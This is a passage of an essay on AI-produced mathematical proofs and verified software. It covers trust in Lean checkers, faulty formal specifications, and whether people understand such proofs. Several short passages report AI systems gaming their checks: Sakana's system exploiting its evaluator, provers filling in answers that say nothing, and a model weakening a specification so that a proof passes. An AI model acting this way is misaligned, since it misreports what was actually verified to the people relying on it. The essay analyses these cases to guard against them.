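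De Moura (2025) goes further, saying in his slides that people don't have to trust Lean's checker because they can export the proof and use another. This is true of any particular checker, but people still have to trust at least one, or trust that several don't all fail in the same way. They can reduce how much they have to trust by choosing a very small checker that many people have examined. People also have to trust something when they check proofs by reading them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

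Kernels have bugs. "Coq Coq Correct!" (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof assistant with a design much like Lean's. Coq's developers list these bugs publicly and consider many of them unlikely to affect anyone by chance, so a mathematician honestly trying to prove something true would rarely encounter one of those.

An AI system might be more likely to find a flaw in a proof checker if it tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts. Sakana's system found the hole in its evaluation code in much this way. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows what such a discovery might look like. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company found that one of Lean's text functions could give two different results. When asked for one character from an impossibly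 distant position in a string, the function returned an empty string under Lean's logical definition, but the compiled version returned the entire string. People could use one tactic to prove that the result was empty and another to prove that it wasn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report, and resolved the rest five days later. The bug was outside the kernel. Exploiting it required a tactic that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean records that as an extra axiom, which the command that lists axioms showed. Anyone who followed the Lean community's guidelines would therefore have rejected the proof. Sutherland ran the same command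 on the Riemann proof and found no extra axiom.

A bug in the kernel itself would be more dangerous, because the list of axioms might look normal. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. Those bugs would also have to make every checker accept the same invalid step. But Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs, and programmers who write a new checker for Lean may copy a misunderstanding from the official kernel. Five checkers therefore offer less protection than five independent ones would. The proofs about con-leche and con-ron add further protection, because they would have exposed a copied misunderstanding.

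The proof's length is also some evidence against cheating. Someone who had found a contradiction could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines, as Trail of Bits did with Fermat's theorem, and wouldn't need 17 million. A proof this long could still depend by accident on a false lemma that a person would struggle to find, but the checkers examine every lemma.

By 22 November, mathematicians had better grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis than for believing many theorems in journals, whose proofs may have been read carefully by only two or three people. The greatest danger for future proofs is probably that developers will train AI systems on the verdicts of particular checkers, and so reward them for exploiting bugs in those checkers. Developers could reduce this danger by keeping at least one good checker out of training, just as testers keep some tests secret.

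## Understanding the specification instead of the artefact

People could trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its 17 million lines of Lean, but, as Hindustan Times notes, someone had to confirm that the statement at the top matched the actual problem. This suggests a position between the two arguments examined so far. People must understand what the check covered, what it assumed, and whether that is what they want, but they need not understand how the artefact works.

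The position is attractive because a specification can be much shorter than the artefact and can stay the same when an AI system rewrites the artefact. But the position still requires some understanding. Someone who knew that a program had passed a formal check, but not what the check was for, would have no reason to use the program for any particular job.

### What it takes to specify sorting

Suppose a firm asks an AI system for a program that sorts numbers, with a machine-checked proof that the output is always in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would be useless, but it would meet this specification and its proof would be valid, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

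The obvious repair is to require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even this can go wrong. If "the same items" means only that every number in one list appears somewhere in the other, the program may turn 200, 250, 200 into 200, 250. Each number has to appear equally often in both lists. For an input x and an output y of n numbers, the specification becomes:

```
y1 ≤ y2 ≤ ... ≤ yn
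for every number v:  count(v, y) = count(v, x)
```

Only one list meets both conditions for any given input, so the specification now determines the output, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program could try every arrangement of the numbers until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so at a billion a second this could take 77 years. The specification also allows the program to e-mail the list to a stranger before returning it. If the firm later sorts employee records by surname, two people called Khan may come out in either order, which matters if it had already arranged them by starting date.

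People can add a requirement for each of these. Some programming languages also let them rule out unwanted actions without listing them, by requiring that a function do nothing except return a value. This would prevent the function from sending the e-mail even if nobody had anticipated it.

### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for gaps like these in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs. The proofs covered the protocols, the complicated rules by which the computers coordinate, and none of the bugs was there. Users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year, although those systems were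 much larger and had far more users.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unproved code that connected the proved code to the network and the disk. When Verdi saved a snapshot of its data, for example, it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between those steps lost data. Three more bugs were in the verification tools. One of these made IronFleet's tools report that everything had passed whenever the program that searched for proofs crashed, even if the code being checked asserted something false.

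The other two were in specifications. A network may deliver the same request twice. IronFleet's program correctly ignored the duplicate, but its specification didn't require it to. The researchers changed seven lines so that the program no longer ignored duplicates, and it still passed verification. If the requests had been bank payments, a customer could have paid twice. IronFleet's developers already knew about the gap but didn't consider it a bug, because their interpretation of the property they had proved differed from the researchers'. In Chapar, an example program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived along with the post announcing it. It checked the post a second time instead, so the check could never fail.

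The three systems were research prototypes, and they are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, the proofs worked very well, and someone who read only the specifications would have missed 14 of the 16 bugs. People who rely on a verified program also have to know what its proof assumes about the tools and the surrounding code.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, solved a problem by Paul Erdős that had been open for about 30 years, with a proof in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, replied that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from the original paper, was still open. Bloom speculated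 that Erdős had miswritten the question when he repeated it later. If so, the Lean statement matched Erdős's later wording but not the question he meant to ask.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes cases where the formal statement itself was wrong. One statement, for another Erdős problem, required m to be nonzero when it should have required n to be nonzero. Another concerned the smallest number of steps after which a pattern repeats. It didn't exclude zero, and every pattern trivially repeats after zero steps, so the theorem's conditions contradicted one another and a prover could prove it in a line or two.

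A prover can also game a statement, much as it can game a test, when the statement leaves the answer for it to fill in. Asked to find every number x for which x² = 4, it can answer "the set of numbers x for which x² = 4". Lean accepts this answer, as *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) points out, even though it doesn't tell the reader that x is 2 or −2.

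Even a short statement can mislead a good mathematician who doesn't know Lean's conventions. Lean gives every division an answer, and defines 2/0 as 0. It also stops subtraction of natural numbers at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0.

Mistakes that make a statement too strong do less harm than mistakes that make it too weak, because a failed proof gives people a reason to recheck the statement. If the statement is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody is prompted to look. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty, unprovable statements. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, and then solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively.

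### How often statements miss their meaning

The same audit ran automatic checkers over 10,318 formal statements from five collections used to test AI provers. The checkers gave 4,833 warnings and proved 398 defects, about one for every 26 statements. This is not an error rate for AI-written mathematics, because people wrote some of the statements, the audit counted several versions of the same collections, and half of the proven defects came from one collection that had assumed statements as axioms. The checkers also couldn't detect when a sensible statement described the wrong problem.

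*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) measured how often AI systems could start with a problem in English and end with a proof of the right theorem in Lean. Earlier work had reported that AI systems translated 97% of problems correctly and proved 69% of formal statements. If both figures had held and the failures had been independent, the systems would have succeeded on about 67% of the problems. The best combination of systems succeeded on about 36%. One reason was that more than half the problems in the widely used miniF2F collection had English and formal versions that didn't match, so a prover could get full credit for solving an easier problem. After the researchers corrected the collection, the best result rose to 70%.

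*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It used 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers that an AI agent had translated into Lean. People had reviewed the 44 that an earlier AI system resolved, and found no mistranslations. If those 44 were a random sample, the 3/n rule would put the error rate at no more than about 7%. They were not, but Adamczewski thinks mistranslated conjectures are probably easier to resolve, which makes it more reassuring that none were found. He still expects some of the 492 translations to be wrong. Conjectures like these are also among the easiest to translate, because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

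Specifications for programs may be harder. Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten short Python programs into a language for verification, write their specifications and try to get them proved. When a requirement was hard to prove, the model fell back on the simplest specification. One search program originally handled numbers with fractions. The model failed to get a proof for those, switched to whole numbers and succeeded, so the proof didn't cover the numbers that the original program accepted. Ten programs are too few to measure how often this happens, but any system that has to both write a specification and satisfy it has an incentive to write a weak one.

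### When the specification is easier to understand

The intermediate position is strongest for an adder, because even a child can understand that the output must equal the sum of the inputs, however hard the arrangement of gates is to follow.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues described a machine-checked proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. A kernel is the program that controls what all other programs on a computer may do. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and its specification had about 4,900 lines of formal logic. Reading the specification was still a large job, although it left out many details of how the kernel worked. Researchers later proved that the specification guarantees properties closer to what users care about, such as that one program can't change another's data without permission. A user can understand that guarantee without reading the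 specification, but also has to know the limits of such guarantees. For example, a later proof that programs can't read one another's secrets didn't cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes.

"Cause no harm" is shorter than either specification, and people seem to understand it until they have to apply it. A payroll program may correctly deduct a court-ordered debt from someone who then can't pay the rent, and it may put a clerk out of work. People disagree about whether either counts as harm, and a version precise enough for a proof would have to settle thousands of such cases. The length of a specification is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand it. A better test is whether they can say which outcomes would violate it, and whether other people affected would agree.

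Mathematicians sometimes fail this test too. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives an example that depends on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. As one counts higher, that share may settle or keep rising and falling. An AI agent disproved the claim for sets whose share settles, and proved it for the highest level that the share keeps approaching. The version for the lowest level is still open. Someone has to know the subject well to see that this ordinary-looking word has three meanings and that the answer depends on which one is used.

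### Adding a model of the world

Many outcomes people care about depend on more than a program's outputs. Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump, and the specification requires that the patient's blood sugar never fall dangerously low. Whether the system meets this requirement also depends on the patient's meals, exercise and metabolism, so nobody can prove that it does from the program alone.

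"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to give guarantees in such cases. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may only limit the probability of failure:

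```
P(the system violates the specification, according to model M) ≤ ε
```

For the pump, ε might be one in a million per year. Doctors would not have to understand the neural network that chose the doses, but someone would have to understand the model and the limit on blood sugar. If the model left out alcohol, which can lower blood sugar for hours, a patient who drank could collapse even though the proof was valid.

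Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024). He argued that proofs about the physical world can at best apply to rough approximations of it, and that nobody has the models or measurements needed for the most worrying threats, such as those involving biology. The objection is strong, because mistaken assumptions about an AI system that acts freely in society could concern almost anything, whereas those in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied concerned a few hundred lines of code around the proved program.

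One response is to use many models instead of one. In "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose weighting candidate models by how well they fit the observations, and blocking an action if any model that is still plausible predicts too much harm. If one candidate accounted for alcohol and the data had not ruled it out, the pump would give less insulin. The paper proves limits on the probability of harm, but only if a correct model is among the candidates. Always acting on the worst prediction would not make the pump safe either, because withholding insulin is also dangerous.

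The proposal therefore looks most promising where people understand the physics well and can list the dangers, as with an electricity grid. It is much less promising for a specification like "cause no harm", because people would have to define harm and model nearly everything that affects it.

### Testing a specification that an AI system wrote

AI systems can write specifications and world models, not just programs. Proving that a specification is right would require a second specification of what the first should achieve, and an AI system might write that one too. Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing a system's specification by verifying an application on top of the system, but concede that this leaves the topmost specification unproved. The regress ends only when people compare something with what they want.

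Another AI model can help with this comparison, but its judgement must then be checked or trusted too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems with formal statements, and it detected 91% of the errors. Only 24% of its warnings were correct. People can check those warnings one by one, but they get no warning about the other 9% of errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI system's review of its own work. The system kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the proofs, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false.

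In mathematics, a person can sometimes write the final statement. Boris Alexeev did this by hand "to guard against AI exploits" when he used Aristotle to formalise a proof about another Erdős problem, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. This is harder for the payroll firm because its clerk knows the pay rules but can't read formal logic, and a logician who can read the specification may not know the rules.

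The clerk can still test the specification with examples. She can enter the £20-an-hour employee's four ten-hour days and have a computer work out what the specification allows. If the firm counts overtime by the day and the answer is £800 instead of £880, the specification is wrong. She can also try answers that it ought to reject. Someone who tried an empty list as an answer would have found the mistake in the first sorting specification at once, without knowing any logic.

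A computer can help her choose the examples. Each employee should have exactly one correct payslip, so the firm can ask for a proof that the specification never allows two. If it sometimes allows two, a solver may be able to find such a case, and the clerk can say which payslip is right. The firm could also have two AI systems write specifications separately, then search for a case where the two specifications give different payslips. This would find the overtime problem unless both systems had made the same mistake.

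People can also check a specification by deriving its consequences and seeing whether any are absurd. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. This showed that IronFleet's specification lacked a rule about duplicates. They also built a tool that damages a program at random and checks whether it still passes verification. With it, they found ways to disable IronFleet's protection against duplicates, but for one function this took 8,015 attempts on average, and people had to specify which functions to damage.

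All these methods require people to know the subject and what they want, but not to understand every line of the specification. Like other testing, they can miss errors in cases nobody tries. But testing the specification is more useful than testing the program, because once the specification is right, a proof that the program meets it covers every input, and people can reuse the examples when an AI system writes a new version. Missing requirements are harder to find. If the specification allowed the program to leak bank details, none of the clerk's examples about pay would reveal it.

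## Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Part of the proof was a computer calculation too long for anyone to repeat by hand, so people were arguing about proofs that no one had read in full long before AI systems wrote any.

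Appel and Haken supposed that some maps needed five colours, and considered one with the fewest countries. Such a map can't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, merging that country with one of its neighbours would give a smaller map, for which four colours would be enough. The same colouring would work for the original map, because the three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country when it is separated again. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if they can rule it out by shrinking the map in a similar way. Appel and Haken drew up a list of arrangements, at least one of which must appear in any smallest five-colour map, and a computer found that every arrangement on the list was reducible, so no such map exists. The list had 1,936 entries, according to *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025).

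### Is a computer's report part of a proof?

In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted this theorem was changing the meaning of "proof". His reasoning was roughly this:

1. A proof must be surveyable, so that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows.
2. Nobody has surveyed the calculations about reducible arrangements, and nobody could.
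3. Mathematicians believe those calculations because a suitably programmed computer reported the results.
4. Such a report is the result of an experiment, like a reading from a laboratory instrument.
5. So people who accept the theorem let experimental evidence into a mathematical proof.

Tymoczko did not doubt the theorem. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues trust him so much that they write "Simon says" in their proofs when his arguments are too long to check. People have much better evidence about computers than the Martians have about Simon, but both rely on an authority.

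The first premise is the weakest. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. Mathematicians also rely on one another's reports. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, is about 10,000 journal pages long by Yu and Jia's estimate, and hardly anyone who uses the result has read them all. Tymoczko could answer that people had at least read each part of that proof, which nobody had done for the computer's calculations.

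In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), the philosopher Tyler Burge instead argued that someone who learns a theorem from a computer can still know it a priori, meaning that the justification doesn't rest on observation. A mathematician who reads a proof has to see the page, but her eyesight only gives her access to the reasoning and isn't evidence for the theorem. In a long proof, she also relies on her memory of earlier steps without first collecting evidence that her memory works. Burge thought people could rely on a computer's result in a similar way, unless they had reason to doubt it.

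There was reason to doubt the software that checked the Riemann proof, since proof checkers have had bugs and AI systems sometimes exploit bugs in whatever scores their work. The people who checked the proof responded by running several checkers on many computers, which gave them partly empirical grounds for accepting it. Tymoczko's conclusion therefore seems right for this case, but it is less worrying than it sounds, because empirical grounds can be very strong. Mathematicians can also miss errors when they read a proof, as they did with Kempe's proof of the four color theorem.

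### What a verdict leaves out

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), the geometer William Thurston attributed the four-colour dispute to people's wish to understand a proof as well as know the result, and thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He measured success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, quotes this passage and considers the essay as relevant now as it was then.

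Thurston had seen what can happen when a mathematician proves results faster than he explains them. Early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but wrote little to help others learn his methods. Mathematicians soon advised students to avoid the subject because they thought he was solving all its open problems. Thurston believed plenty of interesting questions remained, and in his later work he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought.

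The difference between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why is clearest when the theorem has two proofs. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no formula made of arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois soon found a deeper argument, based on the symmetries among an equation's solutions, that also shows which equations such formulas can solve. They can solve x⁵ = 2, for example, but not x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Both proofs justify believing the theorem, but only someone who knows Galois's can say what happens when the equation changes, which is also the test for understanding a program's mechanism.

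Knowing only that a theorem is true can be very useful. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, and a correct proof removes the "if" from all of them. One concerns a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in the 1970s. If the generalised hypothesis is true, a number n is prime whenever it passes the test with every smaller whole number up to 2(ln n)². A 100-digit number needs at most about 106,000 trials. Programmers can now rely on this limit without knowing how Claude and Alpöge proved the hypothesis.

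However, most mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true, so the verdict surprised few. Understanding AI quotes Tao's March 2026 remark that people prized such problems partly because a solution would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. People can't learn about a new connection from a program that reports only that the proof is valid.

### Two complaints about the Riemann proof

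Critics of the Riemann proof may think that a proof nobody has read gives people no good reason to believe the theorem, which is a complaint about trust. Or they may think the proof lacks something valuable even if everyone should believe the theorem, which is a complaint about understanding. The two complaints are easy to confuse. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, convincing people of a theorem and explaining it to them used to be the same act, since only someone who followed a proof could check it.

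The mathematicians who commented on the release mostly complained about a lack of understanding. James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Jonathan Keating calls it a "very big leap forward" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). His remark makes sense only if people can know that the theorem is true without knowing why.

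In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof in the full sense has to be intelligible and shareable, and that proofs have needed these qualities to justify mathematical beliefs. They point out that for most of history, people could prove a theorem only by grasping the ideas that make it true. A reader could then, in principle, check the whole proof alone and so believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

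De Toffoli and Duede describe ordinary proofs well, but their description doesn't support the complaint about trust. Someone who believes a theorem on another's word may have excellent grounds, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians rely on each other outside their own specialities. They also describe the usual explanation of why readable proofs work despite their gaps: mathematicians could in principle write out every step formally. Alpöge and Claude released a proof with every step written out. If people reserve the word "proof" for arguments they can follow, they will need another word for this one, but they will have the same reasons to believe the hypothesis.

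Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, make the complaint about understanding without relying on the complaint about trust. They argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean being well suited to the roles that proofs play in mathematicians' thinking. Kempe's failed proof is a good example of one that has this value without being correct. Percy Heawood, who found the mistake, used Kempe's method of swapping colours to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken built on the method in their proof of the four-colour theorem.

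Yu and Jia want a rule that every proof must have a version that suits whoever has to verify it. For every verifier a and every proof P, there must be a version P′ such that:

```
cost(P′) ≤ β(a)
D(P, P′) ≤ δ(a)
a accepts P′
```

Here β(a) is the most effort the verifier can put in, D measures how much P′ differs in meaning from P, and δ(a) is the largest difference the verifier will accept. A proof checker could handle the entire proof. A mathematician with a week might read a 45-page outline, with short codes called cryptographic hashes in place of the missing parts.

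The proposal depends on D, and Yu and Jia admit that nobody has an agreed way to measure it. A verifier who tolerated almost any departure could accept the single sentence "the hypothesis is true", while one who tolerated none would have to read all 17 million lines. An outline may also leave out the step that is wrong. A hash can show that the missing text is the text a machine checked, but then the machine's check, not the outline, gives people a reason to believe the theorem. The proposal is therefore much better as a way to help people understand proofs than as a condition for trusting them. Yu and Jia also concede that some proofs may have no version that is both short enough for people and faithful enough to the original.

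*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) asks in what sense mathematicians as a group can know a result that none of them has read. One answer is that they know the theorem is true but don't yet know why, much as doctors can know from a good trial that a drug works before they know why it does.

### A checked proof and a readable draft

On the day Alpöge released his proof, mathematicians also received one that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had been trying to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. His 940-page draft covered a wider family of functions than Alpöge's proof. Brian Conrad, his former supervisor, had been reading it and sending detailed comments for months,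 and the two expected to work on it for about another year before more specialists read it.

Alpöge's announcement changed their plans. Conrad told *The Washington Post* that if they said nothing, people would come to believe that human creativity needed AI. A few hours later Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on his blog and asked mathematicians to check it. *Гипотеза Римана* reports that Conrad had so far viewed the proof favourably. Within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. He then wrote that he was not vouching even for the proof's strategy. The draft was also unfinished. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie.

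About 90 people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett, who follows AI mathematics on his personal blog, reported on 30 November that they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. Some of these may be easily repaired slips, such as a missing condition. More seriously, he also reports that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Until somebody proves that step independently, the draft leaves the hypothesis as open as before.

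The two cases count heavily against the complaint about trust. By 22 November nobody had read Alpöge's proof, yet people had excellent grounds for believing its conclusion. Masullo's draft gave people no good grounds for believing the hypothesis, even though an expert had spent months reading it. The comparison is hard on Masullo, who had not finished checking his work and would not have chosen to release it then. It also doesn't count against finished proofs that many experts have studied. But it shows that being readable doesn't make a proof trustworthy, and that people can be justified in trusting a theorem whose proof they haven't read.

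The complaint about understanding is stronger. When Alpöge released his files, only one of the 175,000 or so contained any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, and Alpöge himself could not explain all of the argument. A reader of Masullo's introduction could at least learn that he was trying to use a formula that connects the zeros with facts about arithmetic. His draft might still teach people something, as Kempe's did. But if it depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis, it can't explain why the hypothesis is true, though it might explain how the hypothesis is connected to something else.

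### Should mathematicians publish what they cannot explain?

Tao wants mathematicians to care less about who solves a problem first and more about what he calls digestion. He breaks problem solving into stages. Somebody has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb it into their own work, and finally somebody rewrites it for textbooks, in its most natural form and with its connections to other results. He considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable. AI has sped up finding and verifying proofs much more than the later stages, so he expects proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them.

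Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems already has dozens of proofs by AI systems. Many are probably correct, but Tao reports that no expert has offered to verify and vouch for a substantial number of them. Some of the people who submitted these proofs have said they aren't qualified to judge them.

Tao proposes that people should publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He wrote this in August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, which at first would have failed his test. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly".

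The rule would give authors a strong reason to explain their work, and would save referees from doing it for them. But if Alpöge had kept his files to himself until he could give that talk, nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the proof or begun to explain it. A sensible compromise would let people post an unexplained proof as long as they clearly label it as such, while journals and prize committees wait for the explanation. According to Business Standard, the Clay Mathematics Institute already requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize for a proof of the hypothesis.

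### From 17 million lines to 15 steps

Yu and Jia warned in 2025 that AI systems might produce proofs that people could not shorten or summarise. For a few days the Riemann proof looked like one. Volunteers in a project called rh-trim found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the code. The rest developed the mathematics it needed, much of which was missing from Lean's library. When they deleted everything the main theorems didn't use, the proof became only about 8% shorter, and the reduced version failed to compile.

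Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, succeeded by rewriting the proof instead of pruning it. According to ITHome, Sernau replaced defined terms with their definitions until he had one long, flat argument, which exposed work repeated across separate files. He then simplified the argument and reorganized it into definitions and lemmas. Some parts needed entirely new mathematics. On 25 November the team published a compact version with about 113,000 lines, of which 76,000 are code and the rest comments and blank lines. At a minute a line, eight hours a day, a person could read it in about eight months instead of 99 years. A second version, written for readers, has about 477,000 lines because it includes explanations and a guide. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day and that the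 checking software found no errors.

Several people have also written accounts in ordinary mathematical language, with a great deal of help from AI:

| Account | Length | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | no complete independent human review |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's reconstruction | 1,155 pages | no complete independent human review |
| Rubinstein's exposition of the original proof | 265 pages | some intermediate results still lack readable proofs |
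| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | lists the steps it takes on trust |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages | an outline only |

The main idea is starting to become clear. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero 20 times over at every solution, there can be at most five solutions. Mathematicians count the repetitions using calculus, which doesn't work the same way for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

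Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein has set out the basic argument in 15 steps. The argument connects prime numbers with elliptic curves, a much-studied family of curves that nobody would have expected here. A central part constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These two properties conflict, just as a whole number divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 has to be zero. If the outline is right, the link between primes and elliptic curves is the kind of new connection that Tao had hoped a proof would reveal.

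On 29 November the company Axiom announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of many other number systems. Its Lean proof assumes three published theorems as axioms, and by the next day someone outside the company had confirmed that it compiled and assumed nothing else. People still had to check that the three axioms matched the published theorems. If the extension holds up, it will be good evidence that the method can be reused, but weaker evidence that any person understands it, since an AI system can also extend a proof.

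Sernau stresses that no mathematician has read all of even the shortened proof. Claude wrote all of its code and explanations, and AI models drafted much of the other accounts. McBurnett finds it hopeful that AI is proving good at explaining as well as discovering. Tao is more cautious. In his experience, AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and the most interesting ones too briefly. He also thinks a proof can be written too smoothly, because an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the author struggled and where they should slow down. Readers of a polished guide may overestimate how much they have understood, as Rozenblit and Keil's students did with the photocopier.

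Mathematicians can test whether someone knows why the Riemann hypothesis is true by asking which step of the proof fails for a similar function that doesn't satisfy it. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described such a function, which shares the zeta function's main symmetry but has zeros that violate the hypothesis. They made it by combining two of the functions for which Alpöge and Claude have now proved the generalised hypothesis, so the proof must use something that is true of each of the two functions separately but not of the combination.

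## Repair, change and responsibility

A proved theorem stays true, but a payroll program that is correct this year may be wrong next year if the government changes a tax rule or the firm starts paying double on Sundays. People then have to change the program and answer for its payslips. Good evidence that it works today doesn't give them the knowledge to do either.

### What a program's authors know

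Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory, rather than the program itself. People who have the theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is there, and see how best to meet a new demand.

Suppose an employee earns £20 an hour, and £30 an hour after the first eight hours in a day, so she earns £220 for a ten-hour day. The firm then decides to pay her £40 an hour on Sundays, or £400 for ten hours. A programmer who understands the program might give Sundays their own hourly rate. One who doesn't might keep the old calculation and add £20 for each of the first eight hours and £10 for each of the last two. Both versions pay £400. But if the overtime rate later rises to £35, the second version will pay £410 instead of £400.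 Naur thought programs decay through changes like this, even if each change is correct at the time.

In one of his cases, a second group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler to a larger language. They had its full text, its documentation and advice from its authors. In several major instances, the group proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The authors noticed at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over without the authors' help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

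Naur called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, and he thought nobody could recover the theory from documents alone. A dead program may keep producing useful results, so nobody notices that it is dead until it needs a change. By this standard, an AI-written payroll program was never alive if no person ever understood it.

Two or three anecdotes are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Markus Borg and colleagues tested part of the claim in "Echoes of AI" (2026), with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with AI help, others without. Different developers then modified that code without AI, and the study found no significant difference between the two kinds of code in how long the changes took or in the quality of the resulting code. So code written with AI help may be no harder for other developers to change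 than code written without it. However, the developers making the changes lacked the original programmers' theory of the code in both cases, and a short experiment can't reproduce the way code decays over ten years.

### When people only watch

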